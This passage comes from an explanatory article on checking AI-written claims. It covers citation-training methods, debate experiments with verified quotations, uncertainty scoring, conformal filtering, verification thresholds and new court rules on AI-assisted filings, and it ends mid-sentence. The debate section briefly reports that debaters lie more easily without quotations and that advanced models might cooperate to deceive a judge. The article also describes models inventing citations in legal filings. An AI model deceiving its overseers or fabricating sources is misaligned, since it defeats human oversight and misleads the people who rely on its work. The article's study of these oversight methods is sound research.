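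Reinforcement learning then trained the main model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. In simplified form, the training minimized

**(1 − α)·(loss for low-scoring answers) + α·(distance from the starting model)**

where α is between 0 and 1. The second term kept the model from collapsing into repeating one high-scoring answer.

The researchers tested the system on questions people had typed into Google and on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The table shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported.

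| Version | Google questions | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, without reinforcement learning | 50% | 36% |
| First answer, with reinforcement learning | 61% | 46% |
| Best of 64, without reinforcement learning | 80% | 58% |
| Best of 64 (Google) or 16 (Reddit), with reinforcement learning | 75% | 67% |
| Human-written answer and evidence | 83% | not tested |

With only 115 Google questions and 121 Reddit questions, each figure could be off by six or seven points, but choosing among many candidates clearly helped more than reinforcement learning did. The system could also reply "I don't know" when its best candidate scored below a cutoff. When it answered only about 70% of the questions, its results rose to 90% on the Google questions and 80% on the Reddit questions.

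GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The researchers point out that a correct answer would have been hard to support, because a search is unlikely to find a page saying that Red Bull can't make wings grow.

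### Rewarding text from a trusted corpus

A model can also quote from memory, since it has seen a great deal of reliable text in training. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, developed Quote-Tuning to encourage this, mostly using Llama 2, an open model from 2023. No people rate the answers. The reward is the share of an answer's 25-character sequences that appear somewhere in Wikipedia:

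**QUIP = matching 25-character sequences / all 25-character sequences**

A sentence of 100 characters contains 76 such sequences, and an exact copy scores 100%. Changing one character in the middle breaks 25 of them and lowers the score to 67%, whether that character is a comma or a digit in a date. An accurate paraphrase might score close to zero.

The researchers took 20,000 of the Google questions and had the model answer each one several times. They then looked for pairs of answers in which one scored clearly higher and both were of similar length. Without the length rule, the trained model's answers got shorter. Training used direct preference optimization, which minimizes

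**−log σ(β·log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β·log[π(l)/π₀(l)])**

Here w is the answer that copies more and l is the one that copies less. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as training makes w more probable relative to l than it was under the original model.

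On new Google questions, the average score rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. On the Reddit questions, which weren't in the training data, it rose from 26.8% to 41.4%. Training an untuned version of Llama 2 raised its score for continuing Wikipedia passages from 25.7% to 59.2%. The share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, which the researchers credit to Wikipedia's reliability. Scores on four tests of general ability each fell by less than two points.

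A match shows only that the text appears somewhere in Wikipedia. "Won the award a record six times" is long enough to match, even after the wrong player's name. The score also treats many short copied fragments like one long quotation, and the answer doesn't identify the article they came from. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes software that can help identify the source. It finds passages in a finished answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, and lists the documents that contain them. The software needs access to that data, and a commenter on Arnold's post doubted that the big labs would ever let users see theirs.

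### Letting software copy the words

If a model only points to a passage and software copies the quotation directly from the source document, the model can't miscopy it. Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this approach as "Deterministic Quoting". Several companies now offer developers features that let their models work this way, and Anthropic's *Citations* documents one in detail.

The developer supplies the documents, and the software splits them into sentences. The model writes its answer and attaches pointers to the sentences it relies on. Suppose the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The pointer for a claim about the grass gives characters 0 to 20, and the software copies the first sentence. For a PDF, the pointer gives page numbers instead. A scanned PDF with no extractable text can't be cited.

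Anthropic has described the pointers as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents." This rules out invented passages, but it doesn't guarantee that every extracted value has a citation. In its current documentation, Anthropic warns developers who extract data this way to check that each value has at least one. The guarantee also doesn't cover where the documents came from. If someone supplied a forged *Harlow* opinion, the pointers into it would still be valid.

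Anthropic (2025) reported when it announced the feature that, in internal tests, recall was up to 15% better than with most developers' own citation systems. Endex, a company that makes AI tools for finance, said that invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10% to zero. These figures come from the seller and a customer, but the design should reduce invented passages to zero.

References need the same protection. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that connecting a model to a catalog isn't enough, because the model can still corrupt a record while processing the search results. Software can avoid this by having the model choose a record and then copying the details directly from that record.

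In the clinical test, the models' exact quotations often supported only part of a claim. In one case, a model wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation didn't mention when to start. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the missing support was in the guideline sections the models had read. When another model searched those sections for it, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37% to 85%. Telling the models to quote support for every part of a claim helped most of them, though a gap remained. Better instructions could therefore make many answers easier to check without making the models more knowledgeable.

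*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers only with passages from those papers. The system can't invent a finding, but it can pick the wrong passages. Measured against the passages that human researchers chose, a small specialized model had an F1 score of 53.6 and the best general language model scored 48.7, so a reader would often get different passages from the ones an expert would have picked.

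### Newer ways to train a model to cite

Paying people to rate answers is slow and expensive, so recent methods take the reward from somewhere else. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use the model's own probabilities. If a citation is necessary, removing the cited sentences should make the model less likely to write the same statement. If the citation is sufficient, those sentences alone should keep the statement likely. The reward combines the two tests:

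**reward = log p(statement | cited sentences only) − log p(statement | everything except the cited sentences)**

If a model assigns a statement a probability of 0.16 given only the cited sentence, and 0.02 given only the rest of the document, the reward is log(0.16/0.02), or about 2.1. An irrelevant citation would score near zero or below, because removing it would barely change the probability and the citation alone would not make the statement more likely.

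Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that could already cite sources. For 2,000 pairs of documents and questions, they generated up to ten sets of citations for each statement and trained the model to prefer the set with the highest reward. The preferred sets tended to be longer, so the researchers added random nearby sentences to the other sets, because the model could otherwise have learned simply to cite more. Citation F1 on a test with long documents rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when the trained model also chose among several sets for each answer.

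This reward measures what the model relied on, so it can miss misreadings of the source. If the model misreads a sentence in *Harlow*, that sentence will still look necessary and sufficient for the mistaken claim.

*DR Tulu* (2025), which describes an agent that writes research reports, combines an exact check with a model's judgment. One part of the agent's reward is the share of its citations that lead to a passage it retrieved. For another part, a model scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on whether the cited passages support it fully, partly or not at all. A claim with no citation scores 1 if it didn't need one and 0 if it did. The model also marks whether each claim's evidence is relevant.

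*ATTRICITE* (2026) uses a simpler reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that belongs at a given point in a text. The model gets 1 if it picks the paper that the original author cited and 0 otherwise, even if its choice supports the sentence equally well. It must choose from records it has retrieved from a scholarly index, so it can't make up a reference. *ReCite* (2026) also draws its references from academic databases, and trains a model to work out where a text needs a citation and why.

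*MCite-RL* (2026) trains models to cite particular regions of a page, including charts and tables. Models without this training did badly. GPT-4o, now an old model, cited correctly only 3.4% of the time on one test. Rewarding correct citations raised citation precision and generally made the answers more accurate. A reward for citing could also push a model toward claims that are easy to cite, so accuracy must be measured separately.

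Training a model only to imitate examples can work well when the format is simple. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a system that drafts education plans from interviews and quotes the parents' concerns. Training on examples raised the share of quotations that were exact from 25% to 81%, although the test used only ten interviews. Without this training, GPT-5.4's quotations were exact 47% of the time. Its prompt asked for the parents' own words but didn't specify exact copying, which may explain some of the gap.

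Models also need to learn which sentences should have citations. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) found that people especially want citations for sentences with numbers or personal names. Models chose such sentences less often than people did, by up to 22.6% for numbers and 20.1% for names. Numbers and names are often the easiest details to compare with a source, so models are leaving out some of the citations that readers could check most quickly.

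### Debating with verified quotations

Verified quotations may also help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read a story and argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. A judge saw only the debate, not the story.

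The debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time and then saw what the other had written. Software compared any text a debater marked as a quotation with the story, and labeled it verified if it matched exactly and unverified if it didn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. For comparison, they tested "consultancy," in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the model.

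| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Guessing would get 50% right, and a model judge that could read the story got 92.5%, so debate closed well over half of that gap. Making debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, but making consultants more persuasive lowered it.

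The researchers also used model judges to test how much the quotations mattered. Accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, because the one defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was highest when the debaters could only quote. Consultancy showed the same pattern. The models' own prose made it harder for judges to find the truth, which is good evidence for Arnold's format, at least where the answer is in a text.

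Model judges sometimes believed quotations labelled as unverified, despite their instructions, so it would be safer for software to remove quotations that fail verification than to flag them. When human judges went wrong in debates, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually after choosing poor quotations.

Later results are mixed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) ran debates with models of many strengths, including on the same set of stories, and found signs that a strong judge can remain effective against very persuasive debaters. It also warns that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate helps less when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the original benefit came from finding the evidence.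 It also cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues that found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic.

Elasky and colleagues ran their own tests on programming and logic puzzles, where the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. One model proposed and defended an answer, and a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, compared with hearing only the proposer, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points for itself. In the other two pairs, judges checked less after hearing from the critic. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so the method can be used with less computation.

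### Selection and context

The bakery's lawyer has a single memo from a single model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. It cites a 2023 study in which human consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

Exact quotation doesn't prevent this. Suppose the *Harlow* opinion adds, two pages after the sentence quoted in the memo, that a buyer who accepts late goods without protest gives up any claim to lost profits. If the bakery accepted its ovens without protest, the memo could quote the case exactly, give the right page and still mislead the lawyer. A longer excerpt would help only if it included that later passage.

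Training like GopherCite's is poorly suited to catching such omissions. The researchers gave the reward model the quotation but not the rest of the page, to match what users saw. A quotation that was convincing because it left out a condition could therefore earn a high score. Menick and colleagues acknowledge the danger of cherry-picked evidence and suggest using a second model to find quotations against the claim. The bakery's lawyer could likewise ask another model for the passages in *Harlow* that most help the supplier, verify them with software, and read both sets.

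Some claims can't be supported by quoting a passage. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which would take a list of every president's occupations to support. The memo depends on a similar claim, that no later court has overturned *Harlow*, and checking it still requires a citator.

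## The case for checking where the model is unsure

The lawyer in the first section's example, with $100 to check 40 citations, could look them all up and then spend an hour reading one case carefully. Reading a case picked at random, which the brief has a 5% chance of misstating, would prevent an expected loss of $475. If the lawyer knew which case the model was least sure about, and the brief had a 30% chance of misstating it, spending the hour on that case would prevent an expected loss of $2,850.

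The argument for checking where the model is unsure is that effort should follow the probability of error, whether or not the claim is easy to check. A famous Supreme Court case that appears thousands of times in every model's training data needs little attention, while an obscure appeals court decision needs more, even if checking it takes an hour.

*FaStfact* (2025) applies this idea in a system for scoring the accuracy of long answers. A language model splits the answer into single claims and judges each from its own knowledge. The software searches the web only for claims the model is unsure about, and fetches whole pages as evidence. This reduces searching without missing errors only if the model tends to be unsure where it is wrong, so it matters how researchers measure its uncertainty.

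### Measuring doubt about a single claim

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that it might write next. The simplest way to measure the model's doubt about a claim is to multiply the probabilities of the claim's tokens and treat a low product as a warning.

A low probability can have harmless causes, though. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. A model may be unsure which claim to make next, how to word it, or what the fact is. Only the last suggests an error. Their measure, Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP), tries to remove the other two. A small second model takes the ten likeliest words at each point and decides whether each alternative would keep the meaning of the claim, contradict it, or start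 a different claim. For each word,

**CCP = probability of words that keep the meaning / probability of words that keep or contradict it**

Suppose the memo reads "*Harlow* was a dispute over a late shipment," and the model gave "shipment" a probability of 0.40. It also gave 0.30 to "delivery," which means the same here, 0.10 to "payment," which contradicts it, and 0.20 to "2004," which would have started a different claim about the date of a contract. The probability of 0.40 alone makes "shipment" look doubtful. CCP leaves out "2004" and divides the 0.70 for the two synonyms by the 0.80 for the three remaining words, which gives 0.875. This is higher because the model was mostly choosing between synonyms. The uncertainty of the whole claim is 1 minus the product of the CCP values for its words, leaving out words such as "the."

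The researchers had several models write biographies of 100 famous people. They labeled the English claims with FactScore, a tool that checks claims against Wikipedia, and calculated how often a false claim got a higher uncertainty score than a true one. Guessing would get 50%. On four models, CCP got 58% to 71% and plain probability got 54% to 64%. Using the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether its own claim is true got 53% to 61%.

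CCP looked better on 100 claims that people had labeled. It scored 78%, while FactScore, which could consult Wikipedia, scored 72%. That is impressive for a method that added only 3% to 8% to the running time, but 100 claims is a small test and all of these models are now old. On GPT-4, which the researchers tested in Arabic, CCP scored only 56%. Fadeeva and colleagues attribute this to how few errors GPT-4 made. If they are right, doubt may be harder to use on better models. Newer measures, including the one in *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026), still have to find the few false claims among many true ones.

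Token probabilities also have to be available, and companies that sell access to models often reveal only some of them. Comparing repeated answers doesn't require them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times, with some randomness. GPT-4 then marked whether each new answer supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. If the memo relies on *Harlow* and none of five new memos mentions the case, the lawyer has a reason to check the case first. The obvious drawback is having to generate five more memos.

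A third method uses a separate model, a verifier, which reads the question and answer and returns a score between 0 and 1. The verifier can be much smaller than the model that wrote the answer. It can also look for mistakes that the first model would repeat every time.

### Removing claims until a stated error rate holds

To act on a doubt score, someone has to decide how much doubt is too much. Mohri and Hashimoto choose the cutoff with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to guarantee an error rate on new ones. Their system splits an answer into claims, removes those whose doubt exceeds the cutoff, and merges the rest into a shorter answer.

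Suppose a law firm has checked every claim in nine old memos. For each memo, it finds the lowest score cutoff that would have removed all the false claims. In order, the cutoffs are 0.10, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.90. The firm wants at least 80% of its future memos to contain no false claims, so it takes the eighth cutoff, 0.71, and removes every claim that scores lower.

This works because the next memo also has a lowest safe cutoff, although nobody knows it yet. If the new memo is the same kind of memo as the other nine, its cutoff is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. Eight times out of ten it will be no higher than 0.71, and the filter will remove everything false. With n checked answers and an allowed failure rate α, the firm takes the cutoff at position

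**(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up**

The chance that a filtered answer is entirely correct is then at least 1 − α and, under mild conditions, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With nine memos, the highest possible guarantee is 90%.

The guarantee holds even if the doubt scores are useless, but the filter may then have to remove nearly everything. In tests with GPT-4, using agreement across samples as the score, the share of biographies with no false claims rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the filter kept around half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, the share of correct answers rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics, the improvement was similar, and the filter removed only about a tenth of the claims.

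The filter sometimes leaves an incomplete answer. One problem asked for the sum of three powers of the imaginary number *i*. GPT-4 got one of them wrong, and the filter removed that step, leaving the reader to finish the sum. It removed the whole biography of one Colombian high jumper. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) also notes that the method scores each claim independently. It could therefore remove the memo's account of *Harlow*'s holding and keep a conclusion that depends on it.

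The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the ones used to set the cutoff. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested what happens when they don't by setting the cutoff with claims from GPT-4 and applying it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Some ways of scoring claims still met the target but lost much of their statistical power. A law firm that changes models would probably need to check a new set of memos.

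A small set of checked answers can make the cutoff unreliable even without such a change. Mohri and Hashimoto had 50 answers for each task and used half to set the cutoff. Over 1,000 random splits, the average result was close to the target, but individual results had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A firm that sets its cutoff once doesn't know how far its own result is from the target.

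The researchers also checked the old answers themselves, using Google, because they had found many errors in earlier labels by paid workers. They counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as errors. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that the "error rate" partly measures how many claims nobody could check.

### Accept, reject or escalate

Removing a doubtful claim wastes it if the claim is true. A lawyer would often prefer to pay for a better check. The theory of weak and strong verification from Kiyani and colleagues adds this option. A weak check gives each answer a score w between 0 and 1. The system can then accept the answer, reject it, or escalate it to a strong check. The aim is to minimize

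**P(strong check) + λ₁·P(accept, if wrong) + λ₂·P(reject, if right)**

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each kind of mistake matters. Dividing λ₁ by the share of answers that are wrong gives a, the cost of accepting one wrong answer. Dividing λ₂ by the share that are right gives b, the cost of rejecting one right answer. Both costs are in units of one strong check.

Suppose for now that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right, and so on. The expected costs at score w are then

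**accept: a(1 − w)  reject: b·w  strong check: 1**

As w rises, the expected loss from accepting falls linearly and the expected loss from rejecting rises linearly, while the loss from a strong check stays constant. The best policy is therefore to reject below 1/b, accept above 1 − 1/a, and escalate in between. Choosing the action with the lowest expected loss at every score minimizes the average loss, so no other policy that uses only the score can do better. If 1/b is larger than 1 − 1/a, mistakes do so little harm that a strong check is never worthwhile.

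The bakery's brief includes three claims about case holdings. The strong check is a lawyer's reading, which costs $50 per claim and which we assume is always right. If accepting a wrong claim costs $1,000 and cutting a right one costs $250, because the brief loses a good argument, then a = 20 and b = 5, so the thresholds are 0.20 and 0.95.

| Score | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of rejecting | Cost of a strong check | Best action |
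|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | $20 | $245 | $50 | Accept |
| 0.70 | $300 | $175 | $50 | Escalate |
| 0.10 | $900 | $25 | $50 | Reject |

The total expected cost is $95, compared with $150 for reading all three cases. If a wrong claim cost $10,000, the upper threshold would rise to 0.995 and the lawyer should read the first case too.

If a check's scores are calibrated, they can be used as probabilities in these formulas. How much money the policy saves depends on sharpness, the tendency of scores to fall near 0 or 1. Suppose half the claims in a batch are right. A weak check scores every claim 0.5, while a sharper one scores half of them 0.98 and half 0.02. Both are calibrated. With the weak check, the lawyer has to read every case, at $50 each. The sharper check lets the lawyer accept half the claims at an expected cost of $20 each and reject the rest at an expected cost of $5 each, without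 reading any cases, for an average of $12.50 per claim.

### Learning the thresholds from audits

Verifiers' scores are often badly calibrated in practice. When *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* tested two small verifiers on mathematics problems, both gave wrong answers an average score of about 0.83 or 0.84. A fixed threshold of 0.80 would have accepted many of those wrong answers.

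Kiyani and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm that assumes nothing about the scores and adjusts the thresholds as answers arrive. The user sets two targets: α, the share of wrong answers that the system may accept, and β, the share of right answers that it may reject. Strong checks supply the feedback. When one finds a wrong answer, the accept threshold moves:

**up by η(1 − α)/q if the answer scored above it, or down by ηα/q if it didn't**

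Here η sets the step size, and q is the probability that an answer in that range gets a strong check. The reject threshold moves in a similar way when a strong check finds a right answer, and the two thresholds can't cross.

Answers between the thresholds always get a strong check, so q is 1 there. Answers above the accept threshold would normally get none, so if that threshold is too low, the system keeps accepting wrong answers without detecting them. To prevent this, the algorithm also sends a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers to the strong check.

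Suppose α is 10%, η is 0.01, and the system audits one in ten accepted answers. A wrong answer in the middle range lowers the accept threshold by 0.001. A wrong answer found in an audit raises it by 0.09, because it represents nine others like it that nobody checked. The threshold settles where about one wrong answer in ten scores above it, which is the target.

The error rates stay within the targets plus a margin, whatever the answers or the scores are like, and even if they change over time. For accepted errors, the margin is

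**(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2·ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq)**

where N is the number of wrong answers so far, q is now the lowest audit rate, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The margin is large for a long time. With η = 0.05, q = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. If 2% of claims are wrong, even the first of those takes 50,000 claims. A company that runs a chatbot could collect that many in a day, but the formula promises almost nothing to a lawyer with one brief.

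The algorithm did much better in tests than this worst case. On mathematics problems with both targets at 5%, the final error rates were between 4.3% and 5.3%. But the researchers used different step sizes for different levels of difficulty, and someone starting on a new kind of question would have to guess them.

The number of strong checks saved depended on how decisive the scores were. On small sudoku puzzles, where the model proposed one digit at a time, using the strong check on every step solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87, and using only weak checks solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores were less decisive, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8. The algorithm saves least on hard questions, where people would probably most like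 help.

### Choosing among several cheap verifiers

A verifier that is good enough for easy questions may be overconfident on hard ones. The algorithm in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, called OMVV, keeps a pool of cheap verifiers and learns which to use. Each has its own pair of thresholds. OMVV scores a verifier on each answer by the loss

**λ(s − g)² + (1 − λ)c**

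where s is the verifier's score, g is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, c is the cost of running the verifier, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and cost. The score s combines the verifier's own rating with the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agree.

Suppose λ is 0.5, the answer is right, and two verifiers use 0.10 and 0.20 of the resources of a strong check. If the first scores the answer 0.6 and the second scores it 0.9, their losses are 0.13 and 0.105, so the second is the better choice despite using more resources. If the first had scored the answer 0.8, its loss would have been 0.07 and it would have been the better choice.

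For each answer, OMVV randomly picks only one verifier to run, favoring those with low past losses. It learns g only from strong checks, so it too needs random audits. When an audit finds that an accepted answer is wrong, OMVV uses the result to adjust its thresholds and its choice of verifier but still accepts the answer, whereas the earlier algorithm from Kiyani and colleagues rejects it. This difference is small but important, because a lawyer who discovers a fake case in an audit should take it out of the brief.

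The researchers tested OMVV with two small open models as verifiers, on streams that alternated between easy and hard problems. They compared it with running the earlier algorithm on each verifier alone. Both error targets were 20%. The table gives the better single verifier's result in each column. Costs are per answer, as a share of the cost of a strong check.

| Task | Accuracy, best single verifier | Accuracy, OMVV | Cost, cheapest single verifier | Cost, OMVV |
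|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 69.8% | 73.3% | 34.3% | 30.8% |
| Logic puzzles | 75.0% | 85.5% | 37.2% | 36.6% |
| Trivia | 80.5% | 83.3% | 29.3% | 27.8% |
| Algebra | 93.8% | 96.7% | 27.2% | 26.3% |

OMVV was more accurate and cost less on every task, although some of the savings were tiny. On competition mathematics, it sent 55% of easy problems but only 19% of hard ones to the cheaper verifier, without being given difficulty labels.

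OMVV also met both error targets on every task. The single verifiers accepted between 26% and 84% of wrong answers, against a target of 20%. The wide margin in the guarantee may explain why they missed by so much on streams of a few hundred problems. The comparison doesn't show how much of OMVV's advantage comes from choosing between verifiers, because OMVV also adjusts their scores using agreement among answers. That adjustment may matter a lot when the raw scores of right and wrong answers are so similar.

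Two of the four tasks used GPT-4o, an older model, as the judge for the "strong" check. Any mistakes it made counted as the truth, both in training the thresholds and in measuring accuracy.

### Confident errors

Models are sometimes sure and wrong, which is the most serious weakness of checking where they are unsure. If a model has learned a false version of *Harlow*, it may give that version a high probability and repeat it in all five extra samples. A verifier trained on similar data may agree. Fadeeva and colleagues warn that their scores reflect only the model's internal state, so they are of little use for events after its training data ends. If a court overturned *Harlow* last month, the lawyer would need to check the case even though the model's scores would not reflect the change.

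Small random audits miss most of the errors in the claims a system accepts. If the system accepts 1,000 claims, 20 of which are wrong, auditing 5% of the 1,000 will find one error on average. Audits are mainly useful for estimating how many errors get through, and even that takes a lot of checking. If a firm audits 100 accepted claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be 2% or 3%.

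### Averages that ignore the stakes

A guarantee about the average error rate also counts every error equally. Suppose a year of legal memos contains 100 wrong claims, 90 about docket dates and 10 about holdings. A system that catches every wrong date but accepts every wrong holding meets a target of accepting at most 10% of wrong claims, but the lawyers would have been better off with a system that caught the wrong holdings and accepted the wrong dates.

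Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that their policy uses only the score and ignores the rest of the question and answer. They leave thresholds that depend on context to future work. In the worked example, the lawyer can simply give a wrong holding more weight and raise the threshold. Learning a separate threshold for holdings is harder, because the only data for it would be the 10 wrong holdings, and the margin in the guarantee shrinks only as wrong answers accumulate. Mohri and Hashimoto similarly report that when one cutoff covers several tasks or users, the error rate for any one of them may be far from the target.

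### Something to escalate to

The two-threshold policy also assumes that a strong check exists. Mathematics, sudoku and trivia have known answers, but the memo's prediction about the judge can't be checked against an answer until the ruling. If the model is unsure about that prediction, the lawyer can cut it or give it less weight, but can't escalate it to a strong check. The same is true of the part of the settlement advice that depends on the owner's attitude to risk.

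At the other extreme, software can check some claims for almost nothing. In the worked example, replacing the $50 reading with a perfect check that cost one cent would move the thresholds to 0.00004 and 0.99999. Almost every score would fall between them, so the system would check nearly everything, and measuring doubt would be wasted effort. Real lookups aren't perfect, but they are cheap enough that a lawyer should look up all 40 citations however sure the model is.

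The model's doubt is most useful for claims between these extremes, which a person can check but which would take too much work to check in full. The holdings of the 40 cases are an example if the lawyer doesn't have time to read them all. Using even a mediocre measure of doubt to choose which cases to read is better than choosing at random, provided the lawyer also prioritizes the cases that would do the most damage if the brief had them wrong.

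## The case for checking everything

People who favor checking everything worry that a partial check makes a model's work look safer than it is. Suppose a model helps write a brief that cites 40 cases, and the lawyer reads only the most doubtful ones before filing it. The judge can't tell which cases the lawyer read, and a misstated holding does the same damage regardless of the model's confidence in it. On this view, the lawyer should read all 40 cases or cite fewer.

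The argument for checking every claim applies when errors have serious consequences. Verifying every sentence of a chatbot's restaurant tips would be a waste, but skipping a claim is harder to defend when an error could lose a court case or harm other people. Several courts now forbid leaving any claim unchecked.

### Court rules that require a full check

On November 20, 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, adopted a rule on filings prepared with AI. It is the first federal appeals court to do so, according to *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a report from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawyers and people who represent themselves may still use AI, but they must certify that a person checked the document before it was filed.

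That person must confirm that every cited authority exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that every cited decision supports the arguments. The filing's factual claims must also be based on the case record, and the filing must have no improper purpose, such as delay.

Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the court can penalize offenders by treating the affected issue as waived, striking the document, or dismissing the appeal. It can also fine them and make them pay some of the other side's legal fees. РАПСИ adds that the court can punish the lawyer, the client or both, and can bar a lawyer from practicing before it.

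In December 2025, the Tenth Circuit (2025) ruled against a litigant named Moore in a discrimination case and said it would otherwise have dismissed the appeal as a sanction for Moore's misuse of generative AI.

InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the draft rule, cites the court clerk's explanation to Reuters that lawyers already had a duty to check their filings, but the court kept receiving AI-generated material that nobody had checked properly. The rule covers appeals from Colorado, Kansas, Oklahoma, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming.

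Connecticut's state judges acted five months earlier with a rule, Section 4-9 of the state's Practice Book, that took effect in June 2026. The legal directory Chambers quotes the rule's opening, which cites "the risk that generative AI can create inaccurate factual and legal information," including faulty citations and fabricated quotations and evidence. The rule applies to anyone who uses generative AI to write or edit a court filing. A lawyer who writes a brief and then asks a model to polish it would therefore have the same duty as one who asks the model for a first draft.

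Filers in Connecticut must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI produces. By filing, they represent that they have made "good faith, diligent efforts" to meet their professional and legal obligations, according to Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Those who ignore the rule risk sanctions that end the case. The state's Appellate and Supreme Courts have also published AI rules with further sanctions, according to Law360's *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers On Hook For AI Errors*.

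Other states are taking similar steps. Florida's Supreme Court has issued a rule on AI hallucinations in filings, according to Rabb's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026). A committee that advises Pennsylvania's highest court is considering whether to require court filers to verify AI citations, the Altoona Mirror reports in *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026).

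The rule covers less than the word "everything" suggests. If the bakery's dispute reached the Tenth Circuit, the lawyer would have to check the citation, the quotation, the page number and the holding. The lawyer would also need support in the record for the docket date and the cause of the lost sales. But the prediction about the judge and the advice on settling would never appear in a brief. Because the rule leaves out claims that nobody can verify, a lawyer can comply with it, at least in principle.

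Some lawyers think such rules add nothing. The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar rule that would have made lawyers certify that any AI-generated text had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human." It dropped the proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. An article in the Texas Lawbook called the proposal largely redundant and warned of satellite litigation, meaning side disputes that have little to do with the merits of the case. The Tenth Circuit's clerk agrees that the duty already existed. The new rule mainly makes people state that they have met it, and gives the court more ways to punish them if they haven't.

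Charlotin's database suggests that many people don't meet it. Hicks notes that most of its 2,000-plus decisions involve people representing themselves. That is a good reason for the rules to cover them too. But Henderson reports that Charlotin has seen fewer cases with invented citations this year and credits greater awareness and better models, so the problem may be shrinking as the rules are introduced.

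The database can't show whether other errors are becoming rarer, because it contains only material that a court noticed and wrote about. An opponent can expose an invented case in seconds, but a misstated holding may go unnoticed until somebody reads the opinion, so the database probably misses many more misstatements than fake cases. It also doesn't record how many AI-assisted filings were fine, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

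### What a pass says about the whole text

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much a partial check should reassure anyone. In their model, a text has n claims. It is either reliable, with no false claims, or unreliable, with f false ones. The checker picks b claims at random, never misjudges any of them, and passes the text if all b are true. An unreliable text passes with probability

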